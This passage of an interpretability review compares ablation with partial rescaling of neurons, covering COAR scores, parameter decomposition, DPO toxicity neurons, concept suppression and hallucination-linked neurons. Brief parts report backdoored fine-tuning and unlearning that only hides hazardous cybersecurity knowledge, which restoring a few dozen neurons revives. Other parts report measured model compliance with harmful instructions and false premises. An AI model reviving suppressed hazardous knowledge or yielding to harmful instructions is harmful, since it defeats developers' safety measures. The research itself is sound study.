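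|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 5% | 0.65 | 0.34 | 0.17 |
| ResNet-50 | 10% | 0.48 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| ViT-B/16 | 5% | 0.76 | 0.65 | 0.54 |
| ViT-B/16 | 10% | 0.58 | 0.39 | 0.31 |

An additive formula can thus predict joint ablations fairly well even where single ablations predict them badly, because a COAR score measures a component's average effect when some of the others are already missing. The score therefore captures part of the redundancy that a single ablation misses.

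The scores also work when fewer weight vectors are zeroed than during fitting. Shah and colleagues fitted scores for GPT-2 with 2.5% of its weight vectors zeroed. The correlation was 0.89 with 1% zeroed, 0.85 with 2.5% and 0.83 with 5%. For the language model Phi-2, the corresponding figures were 0.66, 0.66 and 0.58. In the image networks, scores tended to work best near the fraction used to fit them.

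*Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation* also tests turning components down, which is different from zeroing fewer of them. An appendix reports an experiment that halved random sets of filters in a small image network. The resulting scores were very similar to the scores from zeroing and predicted the effects of zeroing new sets. This is direct evidence that halving and zeroing identify the same components as important. It doesn't show that halving has half the effect of zeroing, because the similarity measure and the correlation used to assess the predictions both ignore overall size.

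These results are compatible with critical sets, because random removal almost never zeroes every component in a particular set. If each run zeroes 5% of the components, four given components are all zeroed in about one run in 160,000. Shah and colleagues used 200,000 runs per image for ViT-B/16, their largest vision model. A critical set of four would probably be zeroed together about once in that many runs, which would barely affect the regression.

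### Removals that cancel out

Researchers often try to isolate the part of a network behind some behaviour by ablating everything else and checking that the behaviour remains. With thousands of units to choose from, they can pass this test despite ablating important units, if those units' effects happen to cancel out.

Suppose four discarded units add 3, −3, 2 and −2 to the logit gap. Zeroing or halving all four leaves the gap unchanged, so scaling them by a common factor doesn't expose the problem. Zeroing a random subset does, because it typically shifts the gap by about 2.5. Zeroing only the two positive units lowers the gap by 5.

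Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, built this check into a method for taking networks apart. They split each weight matrix into a sum of simple parts, each of which reads one direction and writes another, much as a neuron does. For every part and input, a small trained network estimates an importance $\rho$ between 0 and 1. Training then multiplies the part by a random mask

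$$m = \rho + (1-\rho)\,t$$

where $t$ is drawn evenly between 0 and 1, and penalises any change in the output. A part with $\rho = 1$ always keeps its full strength, while a part with $\rho = 0$ can end up anywhere between full strength and nothing. A second penalty pushes every $\rho$ towards zero, so a part keeps a high importance only if the output depends on it.

Under this definition, a part is unimportant only if the output survives removing it by any amount, alone or in any combination with full or partial removal of other unimportant parts. The possible masks for $n$ unimportant parts fill an $n$-dimensional cube. Fully ablating all the parts together tests one corner of that cube, and scaling them all by the same factor tests one diagonal. In small artificial networks whose structure was already known, Bushnaq and colleagues recovered that structure almost exactly.

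Random masks can still miss a rare harmful combination, just as COAR's random sets can. Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, therefore added an adversary that uses gradient ascent to search for the permitted masks that change the output most. In a language model with 67 million parameters, their method found about 10,000 active parts, of which the model needed about 205 on a typical token.

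In their results, the loss was 2.72 with every part at full strength and 2.99 with each part reduced all the way to its importance. Random masks, which reduce each part halfway to its importance on average, gave a loss of 2.84. The halfway reduction therefore caused 44% of the full increase, close to the proportional prediction of 50%. Training had selected these parts for surviving partial removal, so arbitrary groups of neurons might not do as well.

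The worst partial removals were much more harmful. After 20 steps of adversarial search, the KL divergence from the original model was 0.83, and after 160 steps it was 25.3. The average effect of random partial removals can look almost proportional even when one of them ruins the output. But Braun and colleagues don't think complete robustness is necessarily desirable. An adversary that can choose a new mask for every token can combine tiny accidental effects that would never add up in normal use. It would have much less freedom to do this if it had to use the same mask across many texts.

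### Communities of neurons

In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (November 2026), Shilov, Fel and colleagues searched Llama-3.1-8B for groups of ordinary MLP neurons that work together. On ten million prompts, they multiplied each neuron's activation by its gradient and kept the five highest-scoring neurons in each layer. They linked neurons that appeared together unusually often, split the network into communities, and tested them by ablation on new prompts.

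One community of six neurons, each in a different layer, promotes words that start with a vowel after "an". After "Diagnostic services play an", the model's top choice is "essential", but zeroing the six neurons changes it to "crucial". Over 8,000 prompts ending in "an", zeroing all six gave a median KL divergence of 4.99, while zeroing six random neurons usually changed almost nothing. Shilov and colleagues call the community "redundant voting" because removing any one neuron does almost no damage but removing several does a lot.

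They didn't test partial rescaling, and we can't infer its effect from redundancy in KL divergence. Suppose the vowel words lead the rest by 8 logits in the intact model, and each of six neurons adds 2 logits to that lead. The neurons' effects on the lead are perfectly additive.

| Intervention | Lead | Probability of a vowel word | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 0.9997 | 0 |
| Zero one neuron | 6 | 0.998 | 0.0015 |
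| Halve all six | 2 | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| Zero all six | −4 | 0.018 | 4.0 |

These neurons look highly redundant when the effect is measured by KL divergence, and halving all of them has only 3% of the effect of switching them all off. Halving has exactly half the effect when it is measured in logits. Measuring the logit gap after each removal would show whether the real neurons are redundant or only look redundant because of the output measure.

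There is some evidence of real interaction between neurons. Shilov and colleagues also zeroed all but four of the MLP neurons in the same six layers, including the community. The four they spared are important on a large share of all prompts. The median KL divergence was 3.15, compared with 4.99 from zeroing the community alone. Some of the other neurons probably suppress the vowel words, like the counterweights that Ahmad and colleagues found, so zeroing them too undoes part of the damage.

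When Shilov and colleagues instead kept the six neurons and the four general ones, and zeroed the rest of the 86,016 neurons in those layers, the median KL divergence was only 0.053. The objection about cancelling errors applies here because this test fully removes a very large set of neurons at once. The objection is weaker than usual because they found the community from gradients on other prompts and didn't choose the removed neurons to make the test succeed. But they tried every combination of the community's layers on each prompt and counted a success if any combination passed, so some of the successes may be due to chance. Zeroing random subsets of the discarded neurons would be a stricter test.

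### Facts spread over many neurons

Most predictions don't depend on such a compact group. With communities of up to 128 neurons, Shilov and colleagues could account for at least one layer's contribution on 10.3% of new prompts, and for at least twelve layers' contributions on 3.3%. The method may have missed some groups, but many computations are probably widely spread, as Shone and Dunlap found for facts.

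A fact can be spread over many neurons without any redundancy. Suppose 40 neurons each add 0.2 logits to the right answer, which leads by 6 logits. Zeroing one neuron lowers the lead to 5.8. Zeroing all 40 lowers it to −2 and makes the answer wrong, while halving all 40 lowers it to 2 and leaves the answer right. Single ablations predict all of this if the experimenter records the changes in logits and adds them up. If the experimenter records only whether the answer is right, every single ablation and the joint halving appear to do nothing.

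Additivity is less likely to hold when changing a group of neurons moves the residual stream a long way. Suppose zeroing any one of 30 neurons in a layer gives a relative displacement of 0.02. If the individual displacements are at right angles to each other, zeroing all 30 neurons gives a displacement of $0.02\sqrt{30}$, or about 0.11. If they all point in the same direction, the total is 0.6. A displacement that large can move the residual stream out of a flat region, even if halving all 30 activations or zeroing a single neuron would leave it inside.

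## Whether ablation predicts the milder changes used in practice

Fine-tuning usually changes every neuron in a model a little, whereas ablation switches a few off completely. The closest comparison of the two concerns direct preference optimisation (DPO), which fine-tunes a model on pairs of texts to favour the preferred text in each pair. Developers use DPO to make models less toxic, among other things. Lee and colleagues (2024) attributed the drop in toxicity to DPO damping a few MLP neurons whose write vectors promote toxic words. If that were the whole explanation, zeroing those neurons would give a rough idea of what DPO achieves by turning them down.

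### Setting neurons to their post-training values

Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, tested this explanation in four models. They trained each one with DPO, then set the toxic neurons in the original model to their post-training activations. To find those neurons, they trained a simple classifier to recognise toxic comments from the model's residual stream. This gave them a "toxicity direction", and they picked the 256 neurons whose write vectors were closest to it. The table shows the toxicity of each model's replies to 1,199 provocative prompts, scored from 0 to 1 by an automatic classifier.

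| | GPT-2 Medium | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-2B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.545 | 0.496 | 0.488 | 0.507 |
| 256 toxic neurons at post-DPO values | 0.465 | 0.488 | 0.482 | 0.455 |
| All neurons that DPO moved away from toxicity | 0.139 | 0.278 | 0.260 | 0.138 |
| Model after DPO | 0.210 | 0.241 | 0.245 | 0.191 |
| Share of DPO's effect due to the 256 neurons | 23.9% | 3.1% | 2.5% | 16.5% |

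With a stricter definition, which counts only neurons whose write vectors promote recognisably toxic words, the share was 20% in GPT-2 Medium and 2% or less in the other models.

Most of the effect came from small shifts across the whole network. DPO moved between 52% and 58% of all MLP neurons away from the toxicity direction and the rest towards it. Setting only the first group to its post-training values nearly matched DPO's result in two models and beat it in the other two. Yang and colleagues think it could beat DPO because it leaves out the neurons that DPO moved towards the toxicity direction.

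They based the new values on each neuron's average activation after training. If they fixed every neuron at that average, they also removed its variation between inputs, as mean ablation does. But changing about half of Llama's neurons did not affect its perplexity on ordinary text, which would be surprising if all those neurons had become constant. They may instead have shifted each activation by the average difference.

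### Wrong neurons or wrong extrapolation?

Zeroing the toxic neurons, setting them to their post-training values and running DPO are three different interventions. DPO changes what a neuron adds to the residual stream from $av$ to $a'v'$, and the difference has two parts:

$$a'v' - av = (a' - a)\,v + a'(v' - v)$$

Setting the neuron to $a'$ in the original model reproduces only the first part. Yang and colleagues report that write vectors before and after DPO had a cosine similarity of 0.99, and they treat the second part as negligible. If the cosine were exactly 0.99 and the length unchanged, the write vector would have moved by 14% of its length, while the average shift for most of Llama's activations was 0.66%. The true cosines may be closer to 1. Changing the activations alone still reproduced at least 85% of DPO's effect in every model.

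An earlier workshop version of the study, *Ablation Is Not Enough to Emulate DPO* (Yang, Sondej and colleagues, 2024), did ablate the most toxic neurons, and this didn't account for DPO's effect either. That version attributes 31.8% of the reduction in toxicity to damped toxic neurons, but the figure comes from projecting activation changes onto the toxicity direction, not from ablation.

Neither experiment tests the proportional prediction, because neither compares a full and a partial reduction of the same neurons. They do show that the neurons with the largest ablation effects may contribute little to a change that involves all neurons. This can happen even if the proportional prediction is exact for every neuron. Suppose that zeroing any one of 250 toxic neurons lowers a toxicity measure by 4 units, while zeroing any one of 200,000 ordinary neurons lowers it by only 0.05 units. If training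 damps every neuron by 10%, the toxic neurons together lower the measure by 100 units and the ordinary neurons lower it by 1,000.

A more basic limitation of ablation is that DPO strengthens many neurons. Roughly half of the neurons in the three larger models had negative activations on average, and 87% did in GPT-2 Medium. If a neuron's write vector points towards toxicity and its activation is negative, the neuron already reduces toxicity, and DPO made the activation more negative. Likewise, DPO increased the positive activations of neurons whose write vectors point away from toxicity. Of the neurons that DPO shifted towards less toxicity, 49% in Llama and 40% to 43% in the other models became stronger in one of these two ways. Zeroing such a neuron changes its activation in the opposite direction from DPO, so the sign of the ablation effect has to be reversed to predict DPO's effect.

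Yang and colleagues then showed how little each neuron needs to change. They multiplied the activations of 55% of the neurons by 0.99 or 1.01, whichever would reduce toxicity, without using any post-training activations. Toxicity fell to DPO's level in Llama and below it in the other three models, but the models' continuations of Wikipedia sentences matched the originals slightly less well.

A 1% change can have such a large effect because all the changes push the output in the same direction. If 250,000 neurons each shift an output by the same small amount, the total is 250,000 times one neuron's shift when the directions agree, but typically only about 500 times when they are random. Predicting the effect of fine-tuning from single ablations therefore requires getting the signs of many tiny effects right, and tiny effects are the most easily lost in numerical noise.

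### Fine-tuned neurons compared with their originals

Ablating a neuron in the original model helps predict its effect in a fine-tuned model only if the neuron keeps its function. Shone and Dunlap compared models neuron by neuron before and after fine-tuning that gave them unusual behaviours, such as a backdoor, which makes a model misbehave when its input contains a trigger. They found that fine-tuning reuses functions that neurons had already learned in pretraining.

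Two more comparisons found little change. *Understanding the Effects of Domain Finetuning on LLMs* (2025) reports that fine-tuning on a specialist subject barely altered the pattern of active neurons. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) used a language model to classify neurons by the texts that activate them. About 3% were specific to reasoning both before and after training for reasoning.

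The neurons that matter most for a particular task can still change. *Targeted Neuron Modulation via Contrastive Pair Search* (2026) identified 200 neurons for each of three tasks in two small models, once before and once after the models were trained to follow instructions. Only 8% to 29% of the neurons were on both lists. The paper concludes that fine-tuning "replaces the circuit", but if thousands of neurons have similar scores, small shifts in those scores can replace most of the list without any neuron changing its function. Either way, a ranking from the original model is a poor guide to which neurons to target in the fine-tuned one.

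Some fine-tuning does change a few neurons drastically. Shone and Dunlap also tested unlearning methods, which are meant to make a model forget hazardous knowledge, in this case about cybersecurity. Most of them appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. A Chinese news report on the study, 新智元's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), gives some of the figures. In several models, restoring a few dozen of about 460,000 neurons to their earlier state made some suppressed answers the most probable again. Four of the methods had strengthened a group of neurons that were active on all text, typically by a factor of 3 to 50.

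Ablation can't be expected to predict the effects of changes that large. Scaling an activation by 3 moves it twice as far as zeroing does, and scaling it by 50 moves it 49 times as far, both in the opposite direction from zeroing. Over such distances, normalisation and thresholds can make the effect far from proportional to the change in activation.

### Suppressing only some of a neuron's activations

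Engineers sometimes want to remove one concept from a model without damaging the rest, but zeroing a neuron that responds to several concepts can damage the others too. Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, found that a neuron's activations on texts about one concept tend to form a bell curve, with a different centre for each concept. Their method, NeuronLens, intervenes only when the activation lies in the target concept's range. In tests on several language models, it still manipulated the target concept effectively, and did substantially less damage to other concepts and to general performance than masking whole neurons.

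Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, compared this approach with a more gradual one, attenuation via posterior probabilities (APP). In their study a "neuron" is one entry of a layer's hidden state, not a hidden unit of an MLP. APP estimates the probability $\pi$ that an activation $a$ came from text about the target concept $c$, assuming that all concepts are equally common:

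$$\pi(a) = \frac{p(a \mid c)}{\sum_m p(a \mid c_m)}, \qquad a_{\text{new}} = (1 - \pi(a))\,a$$

Here $p(a \mid c_m)$ is how often the neuron takes the value $a$ on text about concept $c_m$. The scale factor is $1 - \pi(a)$, which can differ between tokens. APP leaves an activation unchanged if it is more than 2.5 standard deviations from the target concept's mean.

Suppose a neuron averages 10 on sports text and 14 on business text, with a standard deviation of 1 for both, and we want to suppress sports.

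| Original activation | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After full masking | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After range masking | 0 | 0 | 0 | 13 |
| After APP | 0.003 | 0.2 | 6 | 13 |

APP halves the activation only when it is 12, the value at which the two concepts are equally likely. It almost fully ablates a typical sports activation and leaves a typical business activation unchanged. So it differs from turning a neuron down by the same fraction at every activation, although Fereidouni and colleagues call it "partial suppression".

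They tested the methods on five text-classification datasets. Their main measure, selectivity, is the drop in accuracy on the target concept minus the average drop on the other concepts. They also measured how much perplexity rose. These are the results for Gemma-2-2B, with selectivity in percentage points:

| Dataset | Selectivity: full masking | Range masking | APP | Perplexity rise: full masking | Range masking | APP |
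|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 11.5 | 15.1 | 22.4 | 22.87 | 2.26 | 0.57 |
| News topics | 9.6 | 8.1 | 34.7 | 16.91 | 1.03 | 0.39 |
| Emotions | 3.8 | 3.6 | 5.1 | 17.44 | 0.78 | 0.15 |
| Encyclopedia categories | 16.9 | 16.8 | 11.3 | 10.92 | 0.70 | 0.08 |
| Named entities | 13.4 | 13.5 | 7.9 | 23.60 | 1.98 | 0.20 |

Full masking is a good guide to the selectivity of range masking. The two methods' scores were within four points of each other on every dataset and almost identical on three. That makes sense, because both methods target neurons with high activations on the concept and suppress them on typical text about it. But full masking is a very poor guide to side effects, since it raised perplexity 10 to 22 times as much as range masking did. Part of that damage may come from replacing the activations with zero, since these neurons were selected for being highly active.

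APP's selectivity is harder to predict from full masking. APP was more selective than full masking on three datasets and less selective on two, and the rank correlation between the two methods' selectivity is only 0.1. This is weak evidence because there are only five datasets. The methods also differ in which neurons they change, since APP acts on every neuron in the layer and full masking acts on a selected set.

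A fourth method, adaptive dampening, gives a better comparison of milder and stronger suppression. It works on the same kind of neurons as range masking but reduces each activation by an amount that depends on its distance from the concept's mean. In Gemma, its side effects, measured by the rise in perplexity, were 51% to 55% of range masking's across all five datasets. Its intended effect, measured by selectivity, varied more, from 62% to 104% of range masking's.

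The method closest to ordinary partial rescaling is AURA, which multiplies each selected neuron by a fixed factor, however active the neuron is. It was less selective than full masking on four of the five datasets, and on the emotions dataset it harmed the other concepts slightly more than the target. It raised perplexity by 1.2 to 2.8, much less than full masking did. When Fereidouni and colleagues applied the methods to sparse autoencoder latents, AURA was usually more selective than full masking. With one autoencoder, AURA's selectivity on parts of speech was 40.6 points, while full masking's was zero because it hurt the target and the other concepts equally.

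Partial methods work best when a neuron's concepts have clearly separate ranges. Haider and colleagues describe the overlap between ranges as minimal, but Fereidouni and colleagues found everything from clear separation to complete overlap. On their separation score, which runs from 0 to 1, Gemma's neurons averaged 0.31 to 0.41, and the autoencoder latents scored higher on every dataset. The score correlated at 0.77 with the average selectivity of the partial methods and at 0.66 with that of full masking. Fereidouni and colleagues saw the same broad trends in DeepSeek-R1.

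### Learning how far to turn each component

Stoehr, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Activation Scaling for Steering and Interpreting Language Models*, used an optimiser to choose the scale factors. They gave GPT-2 and Pythia models prompts with a false statement, such as "The capital of Germany is Paris", followed by a question about Germany's capital. They learned a multiplier for each component to make the model answer "Berlin", or "Paris" when the multipliers were reversed. The components were whole attention or MLP outputs, or the residual stream itself, at a given layer and token, so each multiplier affects far more than one neuron.

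In this report's notation, the scale factor for component $i$ is

$$s_i = 1 + \beta\alpha_i$$

where $\alpha_i$ is the learned number and $\beta$ sets the overall strength. At $\beta = 1$ the model should prefer the right answer, and at $\beta = -1$ the wrong one. Training also penalised changes to other words' probabilities and encouraged most $\alpha_i$ to stay near zero.

Across many settings, scaling did about as well as adding learned steering vectors, with far fewer adjustable parameters. For a 19-token prompt in GPT-2 XL, scaling the residual stream uses 912 parameters, while steering vectors use about 1.46 million. But in one group of settings, scaling fell short of flipping the answer on new prompts by an average of 1.57 logits, compared with 0.12 for steering vectors.

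Stoehr and colleagues also tested whether scores from full interventions could replace the learned multipliers. They set each multiplier $\alpha_i$ to the component's score from activation patching, which replaces the component's entire output with its output on another prompt. This flipped the answer on the prompt used for scoring and on a second prompt about a different country. The scores from complete replacements were therefore good enough to guide a graded change, but two prompts are very little evidence.

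A linear approximation suggests why this can work. Let $D_i$ be the amount by which zeroing component $i$ lowers the logit gap. If the response curves are straight and the components don't interact, the multipliers change the gap by

$$\sum_i (s_i - 1)\,D_i = \beta\sum_i \alpha_i D_i$$

Setting $\alpha_i = D_i$ turns this into $\beta\sum_i D_i^2$, where every term has the same sign as $\beta$. This strengthens helpful components and weakens harmful ones, with the largest changes to the most influential components. Moderate errors in the individual scores matter little as long as most of the signs are right. But the scores don't determine how large $\beta$ must be to flip the answer, and Stoehr and colleagues had to tune it separately.

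### Sweeps from suppression to amplification

Their training objective asks for opposite effects at $\beta = 1$ and $\beta = -1$, but nothing guarantees this for an ordinary neuron. Zeroing moves an activation as far down as doubling moves it up, so the two effects mirror each other if

$$M(2) - M(1) = M(1) - M(0)$$

Zeroing and doubling Dai and colleagues' fact neurons in BERT had nearly equal and opposite effects on the probability of the right answer, but with their control neurons, both changes lowered it. Even exactly equal and opposite effects would not guarantee that halving a neuron's activation has half the effect of zeroing it. If the output changes with the cube of $s - 1$, where $s$ is the factor multiplying the activation, zeroing and doubling have equal and opposite effects, but halving has only an eighth of the effect of zeroing.

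Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran the widest sweep of ordinary MLP neurons in *H-Neurons*, looking for neurons that predict hallucination, when a model confidently gives a false answer. In six models with 4 to 70 billion parameters, they trained a classifier to tell true answers from false ones by neuron activity, and it needed fewer than one neuron in a thousand. They then multiplied the activations of the neurons associated with false answers by factors from 0 to 3.

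Gao and colleagues measured compliance, meaning going along with a user or prompt at the expense of truth or safety. Four benchmarks tested whether the models accepted false premises, followed misleading passages, abandoned correct answers when challenged, and obeyed harmful instructions. Compliance generally fell when the researchers turned the neurons down and rose when they turned them up. The average slope was about 3.0 for the three smaller models and 2.4 for the three larger ones. If these are percentage points per unit of the scale factor, as the plotted compliance rates suggest, a straight line through the smaller models' results would put compliance about 3 points below normal when the neurons are zeroed and about 6 points above normal when their activations are tripled.

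Turning the neurons down and turning them up therefore tended to have opposite effects, but a single slope can't show whether those effects were equally strong. Suppose compliance is the same at scale factors of 0 and 1, then rises by 4.5 points at 2 and by 9 points at 3. The best-fitting line has a slope of 3.15, close to the average for the smaller models, even though zeroing these neurons has no effect. Amplification influences the slope more because it covers two thirds of the range from 0 to 3.

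Some of the curves also changed direction. In certain models, compliance with false premises and harmful instructions dropped at intermediate factors before rising again. Gao and colleagues suggest that strong amplification pushes the model into unfamiliar internal states. For those models, a full ablation may predict the sign of the effect correctly for a large amplification but incorrectly for a smaller one.

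Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, repeated the search in five models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, on six subjects including law, finance and computer code. Neurons that signalled hallucination well on one subject usually did so poorly on another. On average, their classifiers rated a hallucinated answer as more suspect than a correct one 78% of the time on the subject used for training and 56% of the time on the others, where guessing would give 50%. If the neurons' effects on the output are as specific to a subject as this signal is, a set chosen on trivia questions might give a clean response curve on trivia and a flat one on legal questions.
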